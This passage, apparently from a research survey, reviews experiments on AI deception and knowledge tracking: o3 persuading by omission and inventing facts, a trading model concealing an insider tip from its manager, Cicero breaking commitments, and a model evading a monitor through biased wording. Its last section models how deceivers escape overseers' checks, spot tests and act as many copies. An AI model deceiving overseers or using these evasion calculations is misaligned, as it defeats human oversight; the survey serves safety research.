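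With strict settings, this protection led the receiver to mistake genuinely random senders for impostors and reject offers it should have accepted. Some settings also cut its earnings against one of the deceivers by more than half, and no setting was best against every opponent. Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism, set too sensitively, could produce something like paranoia in people. The tests used simple games in which the receiver knew what each ordinary type would do, and people rarely have such a precise standard of normal behaviour.

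The check on earnings also triggers the alarm when the receiver earns too much. This can protect the receiver, because Sobel's enemy is most helpful just before he exploits the trust he has built. Alon and colleagues compare a suspiciously kind partner to the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, though they also say that this feature of the check could be adjusted.

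## Experiments on whether language models use what a target knows

Alon and colleagues programmed their sender with a model of the receiver. A language model could only have learned a model of its target in training, so researchers have to work out from its behaviour whether its output depends on what the target knows.

Early tests asked language models about written stories. Hagendorff reported in 2024 that newer models did much better than older ones on tasks about false beliefs and deception. But Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that Hagendorff's prompts described what the other character knew and set a goal that called for deception. The models could work out a deceptive move when the prompt contained everything they needed, whereas a real deceiver usually has to find out what the target knows.

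### A game in which telling everything fails

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, used a game called MindGames to test whether language models use what a target knows. The target chooses one of three proposals on a subject such as school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things, such as the school's budget, students' choice of food and animal welfare, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five, and its likes and dislikes vary from game to game.

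Suppose that the persuader wants proposal A. The target gives a proposal one point for each effect it likes and takes one away for each effect it dislikes, counting only the effects it knows about. The scores in one (invented) game might be:

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Those five and the two that help A | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
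| All nine | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The two helpful facts are that A does something the target likes and that C does something it dislikes. Revealing just one of them produces a tie. The other two missing facts make B more appealing to the target, so a persuader who reveals everything loses. Moore and colleagues generated every game with this structure, but which two facts help depends on the target, so no single message works every time. A persuader who mentioned six facts at random would win about 7.5% of games, and one who mentioned more or fewer would win less often.

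To win, the persuader has to mislead by omission, so that the target chooses A when it would have preferred B if it had known everything.

In half the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other half, the persuader had to ask or guess. Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, in three experiments, each with a different kind of target. In the first, the target was a program that chose by adding up scores as in the table. In the second, people acted out values the researchers had assigned them and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

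| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, shown | People, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did very well when it could see what the target knew, winning 65% of games. The right facts changed from game to game, so it couldn't have won that often without tracking each target's knowledge and choosing facts to suit it. When the same information was hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It mentioned 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people, and asked 4.7 questions, compared with 6.1.

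People did slightly worse when they could see the target's knowledge than when they couldn't, though the difference wasn't significant. Some never won a game, and a few won every time. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions, so 29% is probably a poor estimate of how well a practised human persuader could do.

These human results come from an earlier study by the same group, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which tested an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, against the program. The model won 78% of the games in which it could see the target's knowledge, but came 11 points behind people when it couldn't. The 2026 study repeated the test with o3 and added the human targets. o3 did no better when the target's knowledge was hidden, but results from two models from 2024 and 2025 are weak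 evidence about the much stronger ones that have followed.

The earlier study also gives some idea of why the models failed. In the hidden games, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average in its first message, while people revealed 0.5. A hint that it could ask about the target's preferences didn't help. Including an example of a well-played game in the prompt raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%. When it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of games, about the same share as when it could see what the target knew. Each variant had only 20 games, so the percentages are rough.

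Moore and colleagues conclude that people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive moves. They concede that poor planning over several steps, or difficulty with a target that volunteers nothing, could produce the same results. The variants seem to favour these explanations, because a new answer format shouldn't have helped o1-preview so much if it had lacked any usable idea of how facts change a choice. It could use the answers to its questions, but it rarely asked enough questions unless the format prompted it to.

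### Persuading people without asking them much

Against human targets with assigned values, o3 won 51% of the hidden games, in which it could not see the target's knowledge, while asking an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant in these games (p = 0.10), but it was significant in the games where o3 could see the target's knowledge.

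To find out why persuasion had become so much easier, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after reading the same conversations. In the hidden games, only 2% of o3's conversations and 2% of the human persuaders' conversations would have persuaded the program. But the human targets almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, and they made a better one in 19% of games, so they weren't being foolish.

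Part of the explanation is how they treated ties. In the invented game above, a persuader who mentions only the good news about A brings A level with C. The program then stays with C because it chose C first, but a person who can see that the other player wants A may as well agree, since agreeing seems to lose them nothing. People also volunteer information. For example, a target who asks which option would do most for the environment reveals what she values without being asked.

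When targets used their own values, persuaders could also try to change what the targets cared about. In two published conversations about ocean energy, o3 promised that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral, and that reefs built around the turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%. The game's facts covered only whether each proposal raised or lowered things like marine health, so o3 must have made these details up. Both targets chose o3's proposal. The invented details may not have persuaded them, since in the large British trial, telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive.

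Moore and colleagues had to discard most of their games with human targets, keeping 184 of 413 in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. Some of the discarded games were unfinished, but in most, the target's opening choice didn't fit the values they were supposed to have. Targets made this choice before reading any message, so the persuader couldn't have influenced it. The remaining groups are small, and the 94% figure comes from 18 games. When the researchers put the mismatched games back, o3 in the third experiment no longer did significantly better when it could see the target's knowledge than when it couldn't. It still did significantly better than people when both could see that knowledge.

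None of these targets was wary. The program ignores rhetoric, but it accepts every fact it hears, answers honestly about its own values, and infers nothing from the persuader's failure to mention B. The human targets were told to listen to the other player to help them choose. A wary target who knew that the persuader had all the facts would ask about B, and the persuader would have to reveal the facts, evade the question or lie. Each game was also a single conversation, so nobody could learn from an earlier deception.

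The results suggest that persuading a trusting person once takes little knowledge tracking, which fits the trials of personalised persuasion. The experiments didn't test whether the same approach would work on someone with reason to be suspicious. Moore and colleagues predict that people would outperform o3 at persuading targets who think carefully about what they hear. If they are right, o3's success with cooperative strangers would overstate how well it could deceive a careful overseer.

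### Creating a false belief by moving things

A jay that moves a nut after its rival has left gives the rival a false belief without any further signal. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether language models can do something similar. They gave each model a list of beliefs that characters in a simulated building should end up with. The model could send characters in and out of rooms and move or change objects. The characters only watched what happened in front of them.

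To make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine was in the kitchen, for example, a model could put it there while she watched, send her to the lobby, and then move the machine. Some goals were second-order, such as making Liam wrong about what Ava thought. For this, the model could show both of them the machine in the kitchen, send Liam out, and move the machine in front of Ava.

Slater and colleagues tested six models on 120 goals, each in five settings, including a hotel and a military base. They compared the models with 40 people who had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to do better than the people, though its performance varied more between settings than theirs.

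Both models and people found it harder to create false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs. If it created 80% of the true beliefs, it would create about 40% of the false ones. Slater and colleagues call this gap a positive sign for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. That seems optimistic, because creating a false belief also requires making sure a character misses something, and people had the same difficulty. The gap is therefore evidence that the task is harder, not that the models are reluctant to deceive.

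GPT-5's success doesn't contradict o3's failure in the hidden games. In the simulated building, a model can work out what each character believes from its own moves, so it doesn't need to ask them. A record of who was in which room, and when, is enough to achieve the first-order goals, as it may be for a jay. The characters are also even less vigilant than the program in MindGames, because they don't become suspicious when someone repeatedly sends them to the lobby.

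### Changing only what the recipient knows

In MindGames and the simulated building, the researchers told the models what to achieve. In a preprint, the independent researcher Shkolnikov tested whether a model's preference for concealing something depends on whether the recipient already knows it. The study used two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

The scenario comes from a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues. The model plays Alpha, a trading program that receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks, "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?" In one version of the prompt, Amy knows only what Alpha reports about the origin of any trade. In the other, she has already seen the tip and knows that Alpha received it.

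Shkolnikov didn't count the models' answers, because a model that prefers the truth will sometimes produce a false answer by chance when it picks words at random according to their probabilities. Instead, Shkolnikov measured the probability of each answer directly and calculated

P(concealing answer) / [P(concealing answer) + P(truthful answer)]

On average, this was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma when Amy didn't already know, and 13 points higher for Qwen. But the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. The difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the truthful answer was "yes", as in Amy's question above, but only 8 points and 1 point when it was "no", as with "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?" If the models had been answering so as to keep Amy from learning the truth, the wording should have mattered much less.

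The version of the prompt that states that Amy knows also repeats that Alpha had the information early, and this reminder alone might make the truthful answer more likely. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up to test whether the recipient's beliefs were responsible, using control sentences to separate out the effect of language, but it was inconclusive.

Other results also count against a model pursuing a goal of its own. Telling Alpha to maximise returns raised concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealing the tip protected the profit, and by 3 and 4 points when concealment meant losing the profit. A model trying to make money would have become more honest in the second case. This comparison is tentative because the models failed some checks of whether they understood the payoffs. In a separate experiment, Shkolnikov gave Alpha a profit to protect and a reason to hide the tip,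 then added an explicit instruction to credit public analysis for the trade. The instruction raised concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the models hadn't fully adopted this tactic without it.

Researchers can't settle the matter by asking a model afterwards what it intended. Shkolnikov had both models "secretly" choose one of ten options and reply only that they were done. When asked later which they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. The text up to that question was identical in every run, so no run could have contained its own secret choice. When the prompt stated the secret option, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9%, so they can recall a choice that is in their text. But a model's later account of an earlier choice may describe one it never made.

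### Strategy or reflex

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why such results are hard to interpret. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome, and contrast it with deception that is only an innate or learned reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably does too, because nothing suggests that it is trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

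Their main example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may want its owner to form a false belief, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest telling these apart by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably following a habit. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would play differently if she had different beliefs about her opponent.

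Whether a model deceives strategically or by reflex matters for safety because a strategic deceiver could also try to defeat the methods people use to catch it. Developers can measure and correct a reflex such as flattery by ordinary means. But both can produce the same behaviour. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, developers rewarded a model for summarising loan applications in a way that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor missed it. The model may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have learned a habit of describing some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

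They recommend comparing a model's behaviour in closely related situations, as Shkolnikov later did by varying the recipient's knowledge. If the behaviour changes with that knowledge, the model is responding to a cue about the recipient rather than using a fixed exploit. The response could still be a reflex, since a model could learn to be more open whenever the text mentions that somebody already knows. The prompt also gives the model a character to play, and Smith and colleagues doubt that playing a deceptive character counts as strategic deception.

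Researchers could make the reflex explanation less plausible by conveying Amy's knowledge in many unfamiliar ways. In one version, she might have sat in on the call when Alpha got the tip. In another, she might have misheard the tip and think it was about a different company. A model that responded correctly to all of these would need something closer to a general representation of what Amy believes. The peephole experiment with ravens had the same rationale, since it put them in a situation that their experience of other birds hadn't covered.

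A test of suspicion tracking needs a target more like the dog's sceptical owner, but none of these experiments varied how much the target trusted the deceiver. MindGames could be adapted by having the same two players meet repeatedly and showing some targets all nine facts after each game, so that they learn what the persuader withheld. The persuader would know which targets had seen the facts. If it kept sending everyone the same kind of message, it should succeed less often with the informed targets. If it began volunteering facts against its own proposal only to those targets, to win back their trust before a higher-stakes game, it would be adapting its deception to their suspicion.

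## How game-playing AI tracks what other players believe

The targets in those experiments had little reason to expect deception, but players in a hidden-role game know from the start that somebody at the table is lying to them. In *The Resistance: Avalon*, two of the five players are spies who know each other's identity, and the other three form the Resistance. Players take turns proposing a team of two or three for a mission, and everybody votes on each proposal. If it passes, each team member secretly chooses whether the mission should succeed or fail. Resistance members have to choose success, but a spy can choose either, and one vote for failure sabotages the mission. The Resistance needs three successes and the spies need three failures.

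One Resistance member, Merlin, knows who the spies are. If the Resistance wins, a spy called the Assassin guesses which player is Merlin, and the spies win instead if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to use his knowledge without revealing that he has it.

### A probability for every deal of the roles

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon by keeping a probability for every possible assignment of roles. With 10 possible pairs of spies, three Resistance players who could be Merlin and two spies who could be the Assassin, there are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 assignments. Each starts with a probability of 1/60. After each public event, DeepRole multiplies each assignment's probability by the chance that the players would have acted as they did under that assignment. It sets the probabilities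 of impossible assignments to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose Ann and Bob go on the first mission while Cat, Dan and Eve stay behind, and the mission fails. Ann or Bob must be a spy, which rules out the three possible pairs of spies drawn from Cat, Dan and Eve. Ann belongs to four of the remaining seven pairs and Cat to two. If those seven pairs are equally likely, Ann's chance of being a spy rises from 40% to 57%, and Cat's falls from 40% to 29%.

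A success rules nothing out, because a spy may have let the mission succeed. What it shows depends on how spies usually behave. If each spy on a mission sabotages it four times in five (an invented rate), the probabilities are:

| | Ann or Bob is a spy | Cat, Dan or Eve is a spy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | 40% | 40% |
| After a failure, by deduction alone | 57% | 29% |
| After a success | 15% | 57% |

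If Ann is a spy, she can use these numbers to decide whether to sabotage the mission. Sabotage brings her side one of the three failures it needs but makes her a suspect, while a success makes her look much less suspicious than the players who stayed behind. But if spies never sabotaged the first mission, a success would be no evidence of loyalty, and everybody would still have a 40% chance of being a spy. As in poker, the bluff is less convincing the more often spies make it.

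Suppose Ann sabotages the mission and Dan is the other spy. Bob voted for success, so he knows that Ann is a spy. But Ann knows that Cat and Eve can't tell from the mission whether she or Bob sabotaged it, so she can accuse Bob in return. Cat knows that she is loyal, which leaves her with five possible pairs of spies. She puts Ann's chance of being a spy at 60% and Dan's at 40%, so for a two-player mission she would rather take Dan than Ann. Ann can therefore vote for a team of Cat and Dan, which Dan can sabotage.

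DeepRole chooses its moves by a similar calculation, carried out for every player at once. It repeatedly plays through possible continuations and becomes more likely to choose moves that would have led to better results. Because it can't play every continuation to the end, it uses 45 neural networks to estimate each side's chance of winning from the current probabilities. Its choices as a spy therefore depend on how strongly the other players should suspect it. DeepRole tracks suspicion very explicitly, but it uses the public record to work out what the others should believe and doesn't observe what they do believe.

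In one game, DeepRole played Merlin, who is told which players are spies, and voted against teams without spies, apparently to hide that it had this information. In another, a human Merlin kept proposing teams without spies, and DeepRole, playing the Assassin, identified that player as Merlin.

Serrino and colleagues collected 2,189 games between people and DeepRole on a website for Avalon players. When DeepRole joined four people, it won 60% of 80 games, while a person in its place won 48%. The difference is about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain. DeepRole also did better than people in a larger sample where the other four players were copies of DeepRole. A fifth copy won 47% of those games, while a person won 39%.

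DeepRole sent no chat messages and ignored those of other players, so it deceived people only through votes and missions. It trained without human games, and its networks stayed the same throughout play. It began each game by giving equal probability to all 60 possible role assignments, whoever the other players were. People knew which players were programs and could have learned DeepRole's habits, but the published win rates are totals and don't show whether people who played often got better against it.

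*Hidden-Role Games* (2023) solves several simplified versions of Avalon with up to six players exactly rather than approximately.

### Cicero's promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then submit their moves at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that combined a small language model with a separate planning system.

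Cicero used the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player would do, chose its own moves in response, and then wrote messages to fit those moves and the moves it was trying to get from the recipient. It repeated the calculation whenever it sent or received a message.

It didn't try to detect lies. Instead, it asked whether a player would gain by breaking a promise, much as the used-car buyer asks about the mechanic's commission. In outline, the rule is:

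predicted chance of a move ∝ chance suggested by talk and human habit × exp(value of the move to that player / λ)

The constant λ sets how much weight the prediction gives to a player's talk and habits relative to its self-interest. Suppose England's messages suggest an 80% chance that it will retreat and a 20% chance that it will attack. If attacking is worth λ more to England than retreating, the predicted chance of an attack rises to about 40%. If it is worth 2λ more, the chance rises to 65%.

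Cicero also took into account what each player had been told. To predict a player's moves, it used only its own conversation with that player, so privately arranging an attack with an ally didn't change the moves it predicted for the enemy. Before sending a message, it estimated how the players would react and dropped messages that would hurt its plan. Its decisions to withhold information therefore depended on what each player had been told, which is knowledge tracking. It didn't model how its messages would affect a relationship over a game, so it had no representation of growing distrust.

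Cicero played 40 games in an online league, and its opponents were not told that they faced a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its messages as largely honest and helpful. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this, citing messages from the same project. In one game, Cicero made a commitment that the paper says it never intended to keep, and in another exchange it lied about having a girlfriend.

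Both descriptions could be partly right. Cicero tied its messages to the moves it was planning, but it could later change the plan without telling the other players. This control on its messages also applied only to moves on the board, so it would not have stopped Cicero from making up a personal life.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often these things happened. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. People had to enter their planned moves before negotiating, so the researchers could see whether a message changed them. They found:

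| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a detected broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient marked as a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

The figures for broken commitments are rough because only about half of the cases the researchers' program flagged were real, and it missed broken promises about alliances. Still, people suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it seemed to break its word less. They also lied to it more often, in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to other people. Their suspicion of other people wasn't accurate either. They correctly identified five lies in 2,276 messages between people.

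Communication contributed little to Cicero's wins at Diplomacy. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. A program can therefore win at Diplomacy, where players often lie, without being particularly good at deception.

Human players learned to recognise Cicero. They knew that programs were taking part, and on each turn they guessed which players were programs. Their guesses scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed programs and false accusations. People who had played against Cicero before did better than newcomers. The study doesn't show that players also became better at recognising Cicero's lies.

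### Agents that have only a transcript

When DeepRole and Cicero were developed, researchers had to build the tracking of other players into the program. A language model can now play by reading an account of the game, without separately calculating anyone's beliefs.

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) tested four models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, all now very old, in a game where players locked in a house look for a key and one of them is a killer. After each murder, the survivors each make a statement and then vote on whom to banish. Each model's prompt contained the rules, its own role and past actions, the discussions, the votes and any murder it had witnessed.

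With the GPT-3 model Curie, discussion helped the innocent players on balance, raising the share of games in which they banished the killer from 33% to 55%. But it misled some players who had witnessed the murder. Witnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% with it. When GPT-3.5 played the witnesses, they always voted correctly, so the drop may have had more to do with Curie's weakness than with the killer's skill.

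Killers played by more advanced models survived the vote more often in 18 of 24 comparisons, mostly because players who hadn't seen the murder voted against them less often. ("More advanced" is an approximate label, because GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures.) This advantage doesn't seem to come from better tracking of what each player knew. A killer who tracked knowledge would avoid murdering in front of witnesses, but 20% of the more advanced models' murders had a witness, against 21% for the less advanced models. A lie like "I was in the bathroom the whole time" is useful against anyone who wasn't there, so the killer can use it without tracking what each player knows.

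An agent that relies on a transcript has to infer from the text what others know, and early language models did this unreliably. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by Ullman (2023) in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could say that she would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated that she could see inside. The game software in *Hoodwinked* similarly told its players who was in the room.

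Newer work often uses Among Us, a video game in which a few impostors kill their crewmates and try to avoid exposure. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used it in 2025 to study deception by language-model agents. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) analysed 1,100 games between such agents, with over a million tokens (words or parts of words) of discussion. Impostors gave slightly more explanations and denials than other players. They mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and equivocated more under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win.

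A vague answer is safe whatever the listener knows, so an impostor can give one without working out who saw what. A child can similarly follow a rule of saying "I don't know" about anything she wasn't allowed to see. This may explain why impostors favour vagueness, and perhaps also why it rarely wins, since a vague answer gives nobody a reason to suspect someone else.

Players can also deceive by where they go and what they do. *Lies We Can See* (2026) recreates Among Us in Minecraft, a 3D video game, where agents see images of their surroundings, walk around, do tasks and attack each other. Its labels cover deceptive actions as well as deceptive speech, but they don't show whether an agent represented what anybody else had seen.

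### Poker players with notes

A player can learn about opponents only if information carries over from one round to the next. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of poker together in each session. The agents could keep a file of notes between hands in half the sessions and were forbidden to write files in the rest. Separately, the researchers gave the agents advice on poker strategy in half the sessions. They ran each of the four combinations five times, for 20 sessions and about 6,000 observations of one agent playing one hand.

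Researchers graded each agent's understanding of its opponents from 0 to 5. Saying that an opponent is aggressive counts as level 2, predicting what the opponent will do in a given situation as level 3, and commenting on what the opponent believes about the agent as level 5. The researchers also counted targeted bluffs, which an agent makes because it expects that particular opponent to fold.

| | Average highest level per session | Hands with a targeted bluff | Opening moves that fit a standard cautious strategy |
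|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and advice | 3.0 | 18.2% | 67% |
| Notes only | 2.8 | 11.6% | 68% |
| Advice only | 0 | 0% | 79% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% | 78% |

Agents with notes eventually described their opponents in every session, while agents without notes never did. One agent wrote that an opponent called Doyle folds when faced with aggression late in a hand, then successfully bluffed him with a weak hand. Some notes reached level 5, with remarks that an opponent had adapted to the agent's raises.

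This evidence is weaker than it looks because Lin and Hou graded the notes, so an agent that isn't allowed to write notes will score zero however well it understands its opponents. They acknowledge this difference in instructions and suggest a further test in which agents reflect on their opponents but can't keep what they write. They also describe the modelling as unprompted, but they told the agents that got no strategy advice to track opponents.

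The last column, which doesn't depend on the notes, shows that agents with notes played differently, but not that they understood their opponents. Lin and Hou compared 56 descriptions of opponents with how those opponents played, and 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which isn't significantly better than guessing. Stronger descriptions tended to go with more unusual opponents, though (correlation 0.36). Since every player was a copy of the same model, there may have been few real differences to find.

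A bluff based on a wrong description of the opponent can lose money. In the earlier poker example, a bluff earned 40 on average against an opponent who folded 70% of the time. If the agent's notes are wrong and the opponent folds only 30% of the time, the same bluff loses 40 on average. If the notes are right 55% of the time, the average gain is only 4.

The opponents could learn too, since either all three players at a table had notes or none did. This is one of the few studies in which language models try to deceive others who remember them. But the bluff rates count attempts, so they don't show whether bluffs worked less often as the other players' notes grew. The notes also lasted for only one session.

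A better test of whether the notes guide an agent's bluffing would be to give it, halfway through a session, accurate notes on its two opponents with the names swapped. If it then bluffed each opponent according to the other's notes, the notes would be guiding its bluffs. If it soon corrected the mistake, it would also be learning from the play itself.

### Suspicion written out in words

The same question about whether written beliefs matter applies to trained detectors of deception. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define deception so that the definition includes step 5 of the numbered argument, since their deceiver models the target's beliefs and reasons one level above the target. They conclude that a good detector must consider what a suspect wants it to believe.

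Researchers built a collection of 250 games in a simplified version of Avalon, without Merlin or the Assassin, to train a game-playing AI. Language models wrote nearly all of the discussion, following assigned tactics such as sharing evidence or accusing the accuser. After each round, an investigator among the loyal players writes down the case for and against each player, a level of suspicion from minimal to extreme, and what that player believes. For strong suspects, it also writes down what the suspect thinks others believe. The investigator's final list named exactly the two spies in 93.2% of games, compared with 16.7% for picking two of the four other players at random. The mission results alone were enough to identify the spies in only 12 of the 250 games, so most of the evidence came from the discussion.

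Saad and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. Their best trained version identified both spies in 18 games, compared with 12 for Qwen3-8B without this training. Among the large models, Claude Opus 5.5 also identified both spies in 18 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. With only 25 test games, the gap between 18 and 16 means little.

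Training helped less on 20 games played by people. Each trained version judged suspects better than the untrained model from round to round, but its final verdicts weren't reliably better. The version that solved 72% of the artificial games named exactly the right players in only 35% of the human ones. The artificial games may have been easier because the tactics available to a character depended partly on whether it was a spy. A detector trained on them could learn how one language model writes a liar's dialogue. Saad and colleagues concede that the artificial dialogue may lack the hesitations and changes of subject found in human deception.

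The written beliefs may also not be the ones that produce the verdict. A detector could recognise a suspicious phrase, name the speaker and write a plausible account of his intentions. Researchers could test this by editing the account, for example reversing what a suspect supposedly wants the investigator to believe, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Each game is also separate, with no later round in which the spies could learn how they were caught.

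### From the table to the outside world

Players know from the rules of a game how many liars there are and what counts as sabotage. In Avalon, a mission never fails by accident. Suppose instead that half of the missions with no spy on them failed anyway, and that spies always sabotaged. After Ann and Bob's failed mission, the chance that Ann is a spy would then be 47% instead of 57%. Suppose also that there were only a 10% chance that the group contained two spies, and otherwise none. The failed mission would then raise Ann's chance of being a spy only from 4% to about 7%, so she would not be a prime suspect as she is in the game.

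A real deceiver benefits from this uncertainty without calculating anything, but it lacks DeepRole's complete public record for working out what each target suspects. Targets may check a claim privately or talk to somebody the deceiver has never heard of. The game results show that programs can track beliefs well when the rules specify exactly what each player can see. They are much weaker evidence about how well a language model could track a real person's suspicions.

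People at a game table are also unusually alert, since they have all agreed to be lied to, and being fooled has few consequences. Cicero's opponents were much more likely to guess that a program was playing once the researchers had told them to look for one. Saad and colleagues haven't tested their detector outside Avalon. They say an existing test of deception could be tried in health care and the economy, but that test has no hidden roles, so the detector's target would first have to be defined in a new way.

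## Whether a short deception of human overseers could be enough

Spies in Avalon have to get through several missions and votes, each of which gives the other players another chance to catch them. An overseer, meaning a person or institution that checks what an AI system does, might get fewer chances. If one successful deception could do great harm, it matters much less whether the deceiver could keep fooling the same people for years.

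### How exposure builds up

Suppose that each check has a 5% chance of exposing a deceiver and that the checks are independent. The chance that n checks expose the deceiver is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

One check catches 5% of deceivers, 14 catch about half, and sixty catch 95%.

Knowledge tracking helps a deceiver by making exposure less likely at each check. If it cut the chance from 5% to 0.5% (an invented improvement), the share of deceivers who escape would be:

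| Number of checks | Without tracking (5% per check) | With tracking (0.5% per check) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 14 | 49% | 93% |
| 60 | 5% | 74% |

Tracking makes a deceiver 16 times as likely to escape over sixty checks, but makes almost no difference at a single check. So even if the numbered argument were sound, it would apply only to deceivers who face many checks. The length of a deception matters only because longer deceptions usually face more checks. A fraud that nobody examines for ten years faces none, while a plan that takes an afternoon may face dozens if many people have to approve it.

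The calculation also depends on the checks being independent. If the 5% figure means that one deceiver in twenty is always caught and the rest never are, sixty checks will catch the same 5% as one check.

### One success and no second try

In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the claim that people must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try". He tied this to the first moment, if there ever is one, when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. People usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but they couldn't learn from a failure that disempowered them. A deception of human overseers would therefore be long enough if it lasted until that moment, even if they discovered it the next day.

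Carlsmith distinguished several ways AI systems could take over. One system might be able to do so alone, several might cooperate to do so, or several might seek power at about the same time without any agreement. He thought people could plausibly avoid the first and should try to. The argument that one deception could be enough therefore assumes a situation that people may be able to prevent.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to be dangerous. His reason was that a developer able to train a human-level system could also run a huge number of copies of it.

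Having many copies can help or hurt the deceiver, depending on whether they act together or in turn. Suppose that sixty copies act one after another, each with a 5% chance of exposure, and that people shut down the rest as soon as they catch one. People then have a 95% chance of stopping the series before it finishes. If all sixty act at once, 57 succeed on average, and people catch the other three too late to stop them.

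Karnofsky also compared the overseer's position to King Lear's. Lear asks his daughters how much they love him, gives his kingdom to the two who flatter him, and finds out what they are like only once he has no power over them. Similarly, tests that overseers run while in control show only how a system behaves under their control. Sobel's enemy, who tells the truth until the stakes are high, exploits the same limitation. While such a deceiver is behaving well, it sends no false reports, so sixty checks of its work may catch nothing. Step 1 of the numbered argument, which assumes that each use of a deception can give the target evidence, doesn't apply to this period.

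But a deceiver that waits has to recognise the right moment, and overseers can make that harder with tests that look like real opportunities. If 19 apparent opportunities in 20 are tests and a system can't tell which, it will be caught 95% of the time when it acts on one. If it could recognise nine tests in ten and never mistook a real opportunity for a test, about a third of the opportunities that looked real to it would be real. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, though less reliably than people.

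### Many steps and many witnesses

A large harm usually takes more than one act. Somebody has to obtain access, money, equipment or other people's help, and each of these leaves traces. If a plan has 12 steps and five people see each one, it faces 60 checks, even if the final act takes a minute. If each check has a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the chance of staying hidden is about 5%. Preparation is also riskier than waiting, because it gives people something to find.

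This objection to the one-off argument assumes that the witnesses compare what they know. Suppose the odds that a firm is a fraud start at 1 to 1,000, and each warning sign is independent and five times as likely if the firm is a fraud. One sign raises the probability to about 0.5%, which hardly anybody would act on. Six signs together raise it to 94%. Six people who each see a different sign and never talk to each other will probably all do nothing.

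### What Madoff's examiners could have checked

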